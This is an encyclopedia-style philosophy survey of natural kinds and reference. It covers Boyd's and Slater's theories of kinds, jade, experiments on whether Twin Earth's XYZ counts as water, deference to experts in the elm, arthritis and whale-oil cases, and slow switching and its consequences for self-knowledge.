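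Boyd's theory differs from the cluster theory that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein and Searle, in which properties belong to the cluster because speakers associate them with the word. For Boyd, properties belong because causes make them occur together, so the cluster can include properties that nobody has discovered. His theory also answers Devitt's question, since some of the causes lie outside the individual animal, in its mates and its surroundings.

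### Does a kind need a mechanism?

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2015) accepts the clusters but argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because mechanisms can fail. The thermostat in his guest room keeps the temperature steady only while it has power, so if the wiring is bad, a guest can't rely on the room staying warm. Slater could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then the guest would have to rely on the robot. Likewise, a mechanism that holds properties together supports induction only if it is likely to keep working.

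A mechanism is not necessary either. Every up quark has the same charge, spin and mass, and apparently no mechanism keeps these properties together. Boyd's followers can say that the account was never meant for physics, but Slater also finds exceptions in biology. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are separate species that do not interbreed, yet they are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. A biologist can reasonably treat the whole genus *Drosophila* as a kind, but interbreeding can't hold its shared properties together. Slater thinks such similarities may persist from a common ancestor simply because nothing has disrupted them.

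A defender of Boyd could say that reproduction itself is the mechanism, because it copies properties from parent to offspring. But the copying is inaccurate enough to allow evolution, and Slater thinks it is ad hoc to count reproduction as a stabilising mechanism only when a species happens to stay the same. Natural selection can even break up a cluster of properties. If short-beaked and long-beaked birds both do better than those in between, the population may eventually divide in two. A conservationist can still generalise about what the birds will eat over the next ten years.

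Slater therefore defines kinds by the stability of the cluster, whatever its cause. He compares the properties to a clique of five friends. Anyone who sees three of them at the mall can expect the other two to be nearby, although they may all leave in a minute. A cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T is stable if, for many smaller groups of these properties, anything that has the group probably has a good many of the five, and this would still be true if circumstances were somewhat different. An individual need not keep the properties for long. A caterpillar's features go together reliably even though every caterpillar that survives will lose most of them. How stable a cluster must be depends on what a science uses it for.

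Some philosophers object that stability without a cause is only luck. Christopher Peacocke imagines a fair roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times in a row. After seeing fifty reds, we would be wrong to bet on red for the next spin, even though we would win. Peacocke concludes that induction needs some condition that explains the pattern. Slater can reply that the run of reds was never stable, because a slightly different push would have ended it.

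This is a good reply about what a kind is. But people usually can't tell from a pattern alone whether it would have survived a change of circumstances, and finding its cause is often the best evidence they can get. A biologist who accepts Slater's definition therefore has as much reason as before to look for mechanisms.

### Jade, lumped or split

Carl Craver raises a different problem for Boyd, which Slater discusses. Scientists may lump things into one kind or split them into several, "depending on which mechanism one consults". A biologist who goes by interbreeding will count the two fruit flies as two kinds, but she can treat them as one kind if she goes by their shared ancestry. Craver thinks human perspectives and conventions influence the choice.

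He also points out that Boyd's definition may lead to a regress. On that definition, two people's liver cells belong to one kind because mechanisms of the same kind maintain them, but then what makes the mechanisms the same kind? If Boyd says that a further mechanism unites them, the same question arises about that mechanism. Slater worries less than Craver about convention, because he thinks we have to accept that many kinds are relative to a field of study.

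Whether jade counts as one kind or two depends on which property we want to explain. Both minerals are tough because their crystals interlock tightly, so someone explaining toughness will group them together. Someone explaining the density of a piece of jade will separate them, because the two minerals contain different atoms in different arrangements. It is a stretch to call either structure a mechanism, and Slater says the same of the structure of water. But choosing between explanations has the same effect as choosing between mechanisms.

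The table considers what a carver who has worked only with nephrite could correctly predict about jadeite.

| What she has found in nephrite | Is it true of jadeite? |
|---|---|
| It rarely breaks when struck | Yes |
| She can carve it into thin, intricate shapes | Yes |
| It scratches marble | Yes |
| Its density is about 2.9 to 3.0 g/cm³ | No, jadeite's is 3.24 to 3.43 |
| It is rich in calcium and magnesium | No, jadeite is rich in sodium and aluminium |

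Jaegwon Kim thought jade was too mixed for scientific laws because it does not support induction. If all the pieces tested so far happened to be jadeite, we would have no reason to expect the same results from nephrite.

Kim is clearly right about density and composition. His argument also applies to toughness at first, since a carver who knew only nephrite would have no good reason to expect another mineral to be tough just because people called it "jade". But people have now tested both minerals and found that interlocking crystals explain the toughness of each, so they can expect the next piece of jade to be tough without knowing which mineral it is.

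Some of the success of inferences about jade may reflect how people chose the stones. Carvers valued jade partly for its toughness, so they were probably less likely to accept stones that shattered easily. To that extent, "jade is tough" is a rule for sorting stones as well as a discovery about them. This weakens Longy's argument that jade is a common kind because it supports such inferences. It doesn't defeat the argument, because carvers also learned things about jade that they had not used to select it.

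On Slater's account, whether jade is a kind depends on who is using the category. For a carver, toughness, hardness and a good polish go together reliably enough to be useful. A mineralogist also needs to infer density and composition, which she can do if she knows that a stone is nephrite, but not if she knows only that it is jade. For her purposes, nephrite and jadeite are kinds and jade is not.

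The two accounts also treat some new materials differently. Suppose miners discover a third mineral that looks, feels and carves like jade, and is tough because its crystals interlock. It would belong to the carver's kind on Slater's account, and also on Boyd's if we count the interlocking crystals as his mechanism. Now suppose a factory makes a green ceramic with the same useful properties, but something other than interlocking crystals makes it tough. Boyd could exclude the ceramic because its properties have a different cause. Slater could exclude it only if the carver's purposes required more than toughness, hardness and polish, for instance if her customers would pay only for natural stone.

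## Do speakers go by appearance, by structure or by what experts say?

Putnam expected his readers to agree that XYZ is not water, and most philosophers did. Researchers have since put such cases to many other people. Their results matter to the debate about reference because both sides appeal to what speakers would say. Haukioja relies on the claim that we apply "water" to whatever has the hidden property that explains our samples. Chalmers treats a well-informed speaker's judgment about a new stone as evidence of what her word already applied to.

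### Tea, salt water and H2O

In *Water Is Not H2O*, the psychologist Barbara Malt (1994) used four experiments with 159 undergraduates to test whether people decide what to call "water" by how much H2O they think it contains. If they do, they should estimate more H2O in the liquids they call "water" than in those they don't. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that the students estimated tea to be 91 per cent H2O and salt water only 83 per cent, though people call salt water "water" and don't call tea "water". How typical a liquid seemed as an example of water depended more on its importance in human life than on its estimated H2O.

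The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea is water with something added. People call it "tea" because that name is more specific and because the additions make it worth having. "Water" is vague about how much else a sample may contain, so river water qualifies too. On her view, Malt had measured what people call things, which can differ from what they think those things are.

Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's experiments in Italy with laypeople and chemists. Some of their results support Abbott. When they asked 15 people to guess something very similar to water but not called "water", six named the sea, five ice and five rain. These people were giving things that have names of their own, and presumably did not doubt that rain is water. Another 17 people had to guess a kind of water, and four offered white spirit,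 a paint thinner whose Italian name, *acquaragia*, begins with the word for water.

Malt's main result held up too. Laypeople's estimates of H2O content averaged 69 per cent for liquids called "water" and 51 per cent for other liquids, with a large overlap. The chemists' averages were 96 and 68 per cent. For laypeople, a liquid's importance in human life explained about three quarters of the variation in how typical it seemed, while estimated H2O content explained almost none. For chemists, estimated H2O content slightly improved the prediction of typicality. Each task had only 20 to 26 people per group, so the small differences between groups are uncertain.

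These experiments show that a high proportion of H2O isn't enough to make people call a liquid "water". They do not show that a liquid with no H2O could count as water, which is the question in the Twin Earth case. All the liquids in Malt's lists were real, and none was a perfect imitation of water made of something else.

### Robot cats and catoblepas

In 1996, Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton asked participants whether statements about imitations were true. In one story, Tibby the cat turns out to be a robot controlled from Mars. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, by Michael Devitt and Brian Porter, reports that 58 per cent of the answers in one experiment and 76 per cent in another agreed with Kripke and Putnam. A significant number of participants also judged the statements that Tibby is a cat and that she is not a cat to be both true or both false. Braisby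 and his colleagues concluded that these people were switching between two interpretations of the word "cat".

If people have two interpretations in mind, they should be likely to say so when given the chance. In 2009 Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja offered participants the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", but only 17 per cent chose it. James Genone and Tania Lombrozo (2012) asked participants what a speaker was referring to, and concluded that most drew on both the description attached to a word and the word's causal history. They took this to support a hybrid theory, in which a word has one meaning but both factors help to fix its reference.

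Shaun Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), argued that kind words are ambiguous and that the conversation determines which meaning applies. One case they gave participants concerned the catoblepas, a beast that medieval writers described as having a head so heavy that it always hung down. In the case, historians discover that the descriptions came from sightings of wildebeest. On a causal theory, the writers were talking about wildebeest, while on a description theory they were talking about nothing, because no animal fits what they wrote. The participants' judgements shifted with the context, and some people seemed to contradict themselves.

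Devitt and Porter hoped to vindicate the causal theory by testing how people use a word rather than asking them what it refers to. They rewrote the catoblepas story to stress that the writers had seen real animals. Martí reports in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that participants who saw both a causal and a descriptive statement divided almost equally between them. When separate groups each saw only one statement, most people accepted it. The groups were comparable, so at least some of these participants would probably have accepted both.

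Devitt and Porter conclude that the test was flawed. Someone reading the word "catoblepas" for the first time may not know how to use it. This explains the catoblepas results well. It is a less plausible explanation for "cat" or "water", which participants had used since childhood, though the robot from Mars might still confuse them.

### Twin Earth, with three answers to choose from

Kevin Tobia and colleagues used Pam Corcoran's stories about water, gold and tigers. Corcoran had found that average agreement with statements such as "The liquid is water" fell near the middle of the scale, because many people strongly agreed and many strongly disagreed. Tobia and his colleagues added a third option, that there is a sense in which the liquid is water but ultimately there is a sense in which it is not truly water at all.

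The study recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. The table gives their answers about things that looked exactly like the familiar kind but had a different inner structure.

| Kind | A member in one sense, not in another | A member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

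Appearance clearly mattered. When the liquid looked like water but had a different composition, only a quarter gave Putnam's answer and said simply that it was not water, compared with 81 per cent when it also looked different.

A defender of Putnam can read the table differently, because the two-sense option ends with a statement of what is ultimately and truly the case, and that statement favours Putnam. If we count the people who chose it with those who answered "not a member", 79 per cent thought there was at least some sense in which XYZ was not water. Those who chose the two-sense option may have meant only that XYZ could loosely be called "water". Tobia and his colleagues reply that people also give the two-sense answer about a mother who has no feelings for her children, and she is literally a mother. Their example shows that the wording can express two literal senses, but not that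 participants used it that way for XYZ.

In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which a look-alike belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it truly doesn't. Both averages are only a little above the midpoint of 4, but people who firmly recognised two senses should have agreed strongly with both claims.

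Context had a clearer effect. A third experiment divided 456 people among three contexts, two with a rule to apply and one without. In the water stories, one rule required a university to supply its students with water for a practical test, and the other banned a town's residents from making pools of water without approval. People were more willing to count XYZ as water under the town's rule than under the university's, which makes sense because a child can drown in either liquid.

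*Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), by Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, describes three experiments in which both appearance and underlying nature affected people's judgements. People also judged by degree, counting a new sample as a better member of the kind the more closely it resembled the standard ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 600 people read about look-alikes and answered one of three types of question. The results did not support the ambiguity view and were consistent with underlying essence being the only criterion.

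Nationality and schooling may also matter. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others that included a case about a newly discovered liquid that looks, smells and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Indonesian and Indian participants were less inclined than Americans to go by structure in this case, but more inclined to do so in a story about lemons altered by an explosion. The results therefore don't show that either group generally cares less about hidden natures. People with more education gave more weight to structure, especially for water.

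### One meaning, two meanings or different speakers?

Different people may simply be using the words differently. Corcoran's divided responses suggest this, and *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* supports the general idea. It reanalysed earlier data on eight everyday categories and found that for most of them the participants fell into subgroups with different criteria for membership, though the differences were subtle because the criteria were strongly correlated. But differences between people cannot explain why the town's rule and the university's rule produced different answers, since the people who applied one rule had no reason to use "water" differently elsewhere from the people who applied the other. Some individuals must have been adjusting their judgements to the situation.

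The two-sense view easily explains this adjustment. Its defenders compare "water" to "book", which can mean a physical object or the work printed in it. Speakers regularly use "book" to mean one or the other, and can say which, but Devitt and Porter object that nothing similar seems to happen with "water". Someone who says that there is water in the Hoover Dam speaks truly in either sense, and has probably never considered which one she intends. If that is normal, it is hard to see what established two meanings. Few people chose the "on the one hand" answer in 2009, which also counts against the view, though Devitt and Porter distrust experiments that ask people directly about reference.

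A hybrid theory can account for the speaker at the dam, because she has only one meaning to intend. It also fits the graded judgements. Its weakness is that one fixed meaning should not give different answers under different rules. To explain why the answers differ, the hybrid theorist has to let the importance of appearance and structure vary with context. Tobia and colleagues suggest "healthy" as a model. Low sugar and high vitamin content both make a drink healthier, and which matters more depends on who is drinking it, but nobody concludes that "healthy" has two meanings.

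This flexible hybrid explains most of the results, and it is close to Putnam's concession that which properties are important depends on people's interests. But it is hard to refute, because if the weights can shift entirely to appearance in one context and entirely to structure in another, it predicts the same answers as the theory that the word has two senses. Devitt and Porter doubt that one theory will suit every kind term. They expect some to be descriptive, some causal, some ambiguous and some hybrid, which would fit the difference between "ruby" and "topaz".

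When appearance and structure conflict and the speaker has no particular purpose in mind, there may be no fact about which one determines whether the word applies. LaPorte would expect this. Under Field's rule, "XYZ is water" would then be neither true nor false, and a participant forced to answer would have to decide a question that her past use of the word left open.

Martí questions whether such answers should influence theories of reference, because they are first reactions. Each year she asks her students whether pigs would fly if we called birds "pigs", and about 80 per cent say yes. They have mistaken a question about the animals for one about the sentence "Pigs fly", and after discussion they see the difference. But the pig question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the students respond. On many theories, the extension of "water" depends partly on how people are disposed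 to apply the word, so a philosopher who talks a student out of her first answer may be changing her use of it rather than clarifying it.

Martí also points out that externalism does not require every kind word to follow hidden structure, as Putnam's own fallback rule shows. Even if most respondents said that XYZ is water, their answers would count more against Putnam's judgement about the word "water" than against externalism.

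The results also don't directly show what the sailor of 1700 meant by "water". Nearly all the participants had been taught at school that water is H2O. If education leads people to put more weight on structure, some of their agreement with Putnam may result from learning chemistry, and whether chemistry changed the word's meaning is the point in dispute.

### Elms, beeches and the division of linguistic labour

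Most people who have learned that water is H2O couldn't test a sample, and take it on trust from chemists. Putnam thought this dependence was a general feature of language and called it the division of linguistic labour. Many people have reason to wear, buy or sell gold, but only a few need to be able to tell it from other metals, because the rest can rely on them. He compared words like "gold" to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone.

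Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of each was the same, a large deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was referring to elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. Other people in his community could already tell the two trees apart, and what his word referred to depended on how they used it. In his Twin Earth version of the example, the two words are switched. His twin has the same vague idea of a deciduous tree but refers to beeches when he says "elm".

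Experts may be less essential to reference than Putnam suggests. In Kripke's picture, a chain of speakers leads back to the original trees, so "elm" would still refer to elms if every botanist died. Deference requires more than such a chain, because a speaker who defers intends other people, usually experts, to settle what her word applies to. Martí notes that Kripke and Putnam differ about the role of experts, although philosophers often treat their theories as one.

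Putnam also said that "water" did not involve the division of labour before the rise of chemistry, since every adult speaker could recognise water about as well as any other. The sailor of 1700 therefore had no experts to defer to. If his word already excluded XYZ, it did so because of his samples and his interest in what they were made of.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Burge's arthritis patient has a definite false belief, whereas Putnam's elm speaker just knows too little. The patient has had arthritis for years and knows that he has it in his wrists and fingers, that it is painful, and that older people often get it. Then he begins to fear that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor. The doctor says that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

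In Burge's other community, doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider group of conditions that includes the one in the man's thigh, so he is right when he says the same words there. Burge argues that the man has no thoughts about arthritis in that community, because nobody around him has a word for it and he has not acquired the notion in any other way.

A critic can say that the first patient had his own concept, which covered thighs, and was mistaken only about what "arthritis" means to doctors. His fear about his thigh would then have been true, though badly expressed. Burge answers that the patient accepts that he was wrong, instead of telling the doctor that he was right in his own sense of the word. We would also ordinarily say that he feared he had arthritis in his thigh, and by "arthritis" we would mean the same disease that the doctor treats.

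The case is most convincing if the patient accepts the doctor's correction. If he said instead that he didn't care what doctors called it and wanted something for the pain in his wrists and thigh, it would be less clear that he meant by the word what they do. Speakers differ in whether they defer to experts, and how a speaker responds to correction is part of the evidence.

### Recognising a kind and drawing its boundary

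Speakers rely on experts for different things in Putnam's gold example and Burge's arthritis example. A woman who takes a ring to an assayer may agree with him entirely about what would make it gold, but he has a test that she lacks, and he has to examine the ring to answer her. The doctor doesn't need to examine the patient's thigh to say that it has no arthritis, because he is telling the patient what counts as arthritis, and the answer would be the same for any thigh.

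People can rely on experts to identify a material without letting them decide which materials a word covers. A jade buyer may rely on a laboratory to tell her whether a bangle is nephrite, serpentine or glass. She can accept the report and still decide for herself whether serpentine counts as jade. Gemmologists have a convention about that, but they don't discover it by examining the stone. Putnam's examples establish that people defer to experts about identification. Concluding that experts determine the extension of everyday words would require people to defer to them about what those words cover as well.

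Braisby tested this in 2001 with stories about genetically altered living things. Even large genetic changes did not radically alter how people classified them. Participants deferred to experts only under certain conditions, and they also systematically deferred to non-experts. If people deferred only because experts know about hidden essences, they would have had no reason to defer to non-experts. They may partly have been trying to agree with other speakers, expert or not.

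The salmon experiments by Tobia and colleagues test almost directly whether people defer to experts about the boundary of a kind. Participants read about genetically modified fish that grew all year round but otherwise seemed identical to salmon. The laboratory reported that the fish did not belong to the same scientific category as familiar salmon, but that this mattered only for scientific classification. Some participants then considered the fish as subjects for laboratory tests, and others considered them for sale at a farmers' market. Participants in the market group were more willing to call the fish salmon, although both groups had read the scientists' verdict. The researchers found this among 150 people online and again among 193 graduate students, nearly all of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford or Yale. The result among the students makes it unlikely that the effect comes from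 carelessness or poor education. However, the laboratory's report gave participants a strong reason to ignore the scientific category outside science, so the experiment may underestimate how far people normally defer.

Experts do not always apply the stricter boundary. In the Italian study, Mazzuca and colleagues asked 48 laypeople and 62 chemists whether various liquids were "a type of water". The two groups gave much the same answers, but the chemists were more willing to add that a liquid was "only partly water", even when people ordinarily call it water. A layperson who asked a chemist whether pond water is water could therefore hear yes or "only partly", depending on how she phrased the question.

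### Is whale oil fish oil?

In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether to follow the experts. State law required inspectors to check fish oil before sale, for a fee. James Maurice, an inspector, sued the dealer Samuel Judd over uninspected casks. Judd replied that they contained whale oil, and that a whale is not a fish. The historian D. Graham Burnett tells the story of *Maurice v. Judd* in *Trying Leviathan* (2007).

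Judd's leading witness was Samuel Latham Mitchill, the most eminent naturalist in the city, who testified that a whale was no more a fish than a man was. Naturalists had good reasons for this view, since whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young. People in the oil trade sided with Judd for a different reason. They used "fish oil" for a product that came mainly from the livers of fish such as cod, and they traded whale oil under other names. They could have given this reason even if they thought whales were fish.

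The naturalists and the dealers agreed about Judd's casks but not about what made something fish oil. If someone had pressed oil from whole herring, a naturalist would have had to call it fish oil, because herring are fish, but a dealer who used the phrase only for liver oil would not have. A juror who wanted to defer to experts about the phrase would first have had to choose between the naturalists and the dealers.

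The jury followed neither and found for Maurice. On LaPorte's view they need not have been mistaken, because "fish" may not yet have excluded whales. A realist can say that it already did, and that the jurors were like Burge's patient before he saw his doctor. But the patient accepted his doctor's correction, while the jurors heard Mitchill's testimony and rejected it. That is some evidence that they had never intended naturalists to decide what counted as a fish. The evidence is imperfect because they were interpreting a law, and may have asked what the legislators had meant or what the inspections were for. The legislators later changed the law to exempt whale oil, as the dealers wanted, without deciding whether whales were fish.

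### When deference gives no answer

Deferring to experts gives a word a definite boundary only if the experts agree on one. Hendry counts heavy water as water, but Needham counts it as a different substance. So a speaker who says she means by "water" whatever the specialists mean has not yet settled whether the word covers heavy water. She could follow the majority, but the majority view may change, and she would then need a reason to think that the meaning of her word had not changed with it.

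Experts can also agree with one another and still be the wrong people to follow. Botanists classify a tomato as a fruit because of how it develops from the flower, but knowing this doesn't help a cook decide what to serve it with. Machery and Selja Seppälä found that some people agree both that tomatoes are in a sense vegetables and that in a sense they are not really vegetables.

Heavy water raises both difficulties. Suppose all chemists accepted Hendry's rule because it treats the isotopes of every element alike. A person who keeps fish could accept the rule too, and trust a chemist completely to tell her what was in a bottle. She would still be unwise to order "water" for her tank if that meant accepting anything a chemist calls water, which could include heavy water.

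## Can a concept change its reference without its owner noticing?

People who rely on others for the meaning of a word can move to a place where it is used differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013), British and American English swap the names "chicory" and "endive" for two salad greens that look alike to an untrained eye. An American who settles in London will at first order the wrong one. After twenty years of buying chicory and discussing it with her neighbours, she probably means what they mean by the word, though she may never have noticed a change.

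### Moving to Twin Earth unawares

Burge described a more extreme case in 1988, and Boghossian (2010) tells a version of it in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, about a man called Peter. Someone secretly moves Peter from Earth to Twin Earth, and he notices no interruption and never finds out. On his first morning he looks at a lake of XYZ and says that it is full of water. Most philosophers think he is wrong, because his word still refers to H2O. He then spends years drinking XYZ, washing in it and talking about it with people whose word "water" has always referred to it. Most philosophers agree that by then at least some of the thoughts he expresses with "water" are about XYZ. If he now says that the lake is full of water, he is right, although the remark feels no different to him from the false one he made on his first morning.

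Philosophers call this slow switching, but they rarely say how slow it is. Jane Heal pointed out in 1998 that a few days after the move, Peter would explain what he meant by "water" with a mix of examples, such as last week's bath, the ice he skated on last winter and the glass in front of him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, she thinks the switch happens when the samples he remembers from the new planet become the standard for what counts as water. If so, there could be a long period in which neither planet's samples clearly set the standard.

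### One concept, two or a blend

Philosophers disagree about what happens to Peter's old concept. Michael Tye argued in 1998 that the new one replaces it. Burge and Boghossian think Peter keeps the old concept and acquires a second, which he can't tell apart from the first. On their view, he uses the old one when he remembers his childhood and the new one when he asks for a drink. He might instead end up with a single concept that is true of both liquids.

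Tye argues from a remark Peter might make after the switch: that water is all he drinks now, but that years ago he drank it with gin. Peter is comparing his present habits with his past ones, so he must mean the same liquid throughout. He now drinks XYZ, so Tye concludes that his memory is about XYZ too. Heal replies that the argument works equally well in reverse. Peter drank H2O with his gin, so if he means the same liquid throughout, his remark about the present is about H2O. The remark therefore supports neither conclusion.

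Replacement also turns some true memories into false ones. Peter remembers that he found water delicious as a child, but if his memory is now about XYZ, it is false, because he had never tasted XYZ then. Peter Ludlow defended this result in the 1990s by arguing that memory should give us information in terms that suit our present surroundings. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water should remember it on Twin Earth as a fact about the local liquid. This defence works well for general knowledge but poorly for memories of particular events, such as an afternoon by a lake.

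Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting Peter's words by his present surroundings unless there is a reason not to. One reason may be that Peter means to report a particular event that took place on Earth. Goldberg thinks this reason is enough if Peter would also reject the Twin Earth interpretation once he learned about the move. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, complains that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory.

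### How Madagascar got its name

In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" as a real example of a name whose reference changed unintentionally. The name had referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island, believing he was following local usage.

*Proper name change* (1998) explains why this is a problem for Kripke. In Kripke's picture, Polo's word referred to whatever his informants' word referred to, which was the mainland. A chain of speakers connects us to Polo, so our word should refer to the mainland too. But it refers to the island, though nobody decided to change it. Evans still thought that causes help to determine what a name refers to, but he denied that the original naming fixes its reference permanently.

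The example simplifies the history. Some scholars think that the place Polo described was Mogadishu, on the Somali coast, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) argues that the decisive shift came in the sixteenth century, long after his death. A gradual shift fits Devitt's theory, on which later groundings help to fix reference. Each sailor who used the name while looking at the island would have strengthened its link to the island. In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson defends the causal theory differently, by treating each use of a name as an event, some of whose features become clear only in retrospect. Perhaps an early use of "Madagascar" can turn out to have been about the island, just as a battle can turn out to have been the first of a war.

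The reference of "Madagascar" changed, but perhaps not for any single speaker. Polo might have meant the mainland all his life, while later sailors meant the island from the first time they used the name. The American in London is a better example of a change within one person.

### The argument about two lakes

Suppose Peter, long after his move, remembers a lake on Earth while looking at a lake on Twin Earth. He reasons that there was water in that lake and there is water in this one, so both lakes have held water. The table shows how to evaluate this reasoning under each account of his concept.

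| What "water" expresses | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Is the reasoning valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement: XYZ throughout | False | True | False | Yes |
| Two concepts: H2O in the memory, XYZ in the observation | True | True | False | No |
| Blend: either liquid throughout | True | True | True | Yes |

Boghossian thinks Peter has two concepts. The premises are then true, but the conclusion is false whichever concept it contains, since no single liquid has been in both lakes. Peter has equivocated, like someone who infers from "banks lend money" that river banks lend money. But Peter could never find his mistake just by thinking, as that person could. A man exactly like Peter on the inside who had always lived on Twin Earth could reason validly in the same words. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) argues that duplicates can differ in this way only if what people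 think depends partly on their surroundings.

Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, presents the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

- A rational person can avoid simple fallacies just by reflecting.
- Peter cannot avoid his fallacy by reflecting.
- Peter is fully rational.

The first claim is attractive because it separates people who lack information from people who handle their information badly. Boghossian's example of the second kind is a television pundit who said that he had been on welfare and food stamps and that no one had helped him. Peter doesn't seem to be like the pundit, because he lacks only the information that he has moved.

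### Can Peter's reasoning be saved?

On Tye's replacement view, Peter reasons validly from a false memory, so his only mistake is one of fact. Burge reaches a similar result while allowing Peter both concepts. He holds that memory preserves the content of a thought when we use it in reasoning. When Peter begins with the lake on Earth, "water" therefore means H2O in every step, and his mistake is believing there is H2O in the lake in front of him. Boghossian objects, following Jessica Brown, that the result then depends on the order of the premises. If Peter looked at the local lake first and remembered the other one afterwards, the whole argument would be about XYZ, and his memory would be the false premise. The order in which someone considers two premises shouldn't determine which one is false.

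Stalnaker suggests that such a reasoner relies on an unstated assumption. He imagines a man who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another and thinks they belong to the same ship. The man thinks "this ship is an aircraft carrier" and "this ship is British", and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. If we add the false assumption that the two ships are the same, his reasoning becomes valid. Peter might similarly be assuming that the two liquids are the same.

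Boghossian replies that Peter cannot have this assumption in mind, because he has only one word for the liquids and doesn't know that he has two concepts. We would have to teach him a new word and some chemistry before we could tell him that water isn't twater. Boghossian compares him to a mathematician whose proof is missing a step he has never thought of. The mathematician isn't presupposing that step just because he would accept it once someone explained it.

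This objection seems too strong. Peter can wonder whether the liquid in that lake was the same as the liquid in this one, just as he can wonder whether two green stones are the same mineral. Boghossian allows that Peter could think "this is that" about the two liquids, but argues that their sameness will seem so obvious to him that he would find it absurd to guard against a mistake. That explains why Peter never states the assumption. Stalnaker can accept this, since in his view we presuppose most things by overlooking the possibilities in which they are false.

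Other philosophers accept that Peter reasons invalidly. Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria compare rationality to morality, which some people think depends partly on luck, and hold that Peter has had bad luck. De Sá Pereira accepts that a reasoner can be blind to his own reasoning. By 2012 Tye, writing with Mark Sainsbury, had also adopted a new view, that Peter is rational although his argument is invalid. They compare him to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs. If the last "Rudolph" names a man, the argument is invalid, but a listener with no reason to suspect a second Rudolph is not irrational to accept it.

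Boghossian replies that the careless pundit had no suspicions either, so Sainsbury and Tye must explain why Peter has an excuse and the pundit doesn't. They can say that the pundit already had all the information he needed, while Peter needed to learn something about the world. Boghossian thinks this assumes the disputed claim that someone's concepts can differ without his being able to tell by introspection. But the contrast between the two men is clear enough without any theory of concepts. Excusing Peter this way does mean giving up the idea that rational people can always check a simple argument just by thinking about it.

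A thinker can also make the opposite mistake and take one concept for two. In another of Boghossian's examples, Paul learns the word "chat" from a French nanny without ever seeing a cat, and comes to believe that all *chats* have tails. He then meets a tailless Manx cat in England and concludes that not all cats have tails. If deference gives him the ordinary concept of a cat in both languages, he has contradicted himself and could not discover this by reflection. *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed* (2014) argues that these problems of reasoning challenge every theory of content and that externalists have the more promising replies.

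### Does Peter know what he is thinking?

Boghossian had raised a different problem in 1989, about self-knowledge. Burge had argued that some judgements about one's own thoughts cannot be wrong. If Peter judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", making the judgement involves thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true on either planet.

Suppose someone tells Peter that he has moved between the planets several times, but not when. As *Deference and Self-Knowledge* explains, he can't tell which liquid he was thinking about last year. Boghossian argues that if Peter has forgotten nothing and doesn't know today what he was thinking then, he never knew it. Burge replies that memory can preserve the earlier thought, so Peter may still know what he thought even though he can't say how it differs from the matching thought about the other liquid. Anthony Brueckner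 replies that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. For example, a driver who knows that she has seen a barn may lose that knowledge when she enters a county full of fake barns.

In 1992, Ted Warfield questioned whether the possibility of switching matters for people who haven't been switched. On a common view of knowledge, a driver in ordinary countryside can know that she sees a real barn without ruling out fakes, because fakes are not a relevant possibility there. Secret trips to Twin Earth are normally irrelevant too. Warfield concluded that the switching story shows only that people could lack self-knowledge in unusual circumstances.

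Ludlow answered that switches are common. His examples include "chicory" and "pragmatism", which stands for similar but different theses in different philosophical circles. Boghossian also says that anyone who defers to experts will pick up twin concepts while drifting between communities with different standards. Warfield replied in 1997 that externalism and self-knowledge would be compatible even if switches were frequent, since both could still hold in a world where they weren't. He is right about compatibility, but his reply doesn't remove the worry for someone who lives where switches are frequent. A better reply is that a short visit doesn't change what a person's words mean. A philosopher who spends an afternoon at a conference on pragmatism probably misunderstands some of the speakers without acquiring a new concept.

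### Signs of a switch

If introspection can't reveal a switch, the evidence has to come from outside. The American in London might read a recipe from home and find that it doesn't match the vegetable in her kitchen. Peter might compare liquid from the lake with a bottle of water he had brought from Earth, though he would have to test them under unusual conditions, because they behave alike at normal temperatures and pressures. Predictions that combine old knowledge with new observations may also begin to fail. A failed prediction is only a reason to investigate, since a faulty memory or a poor measurement could also explain it.

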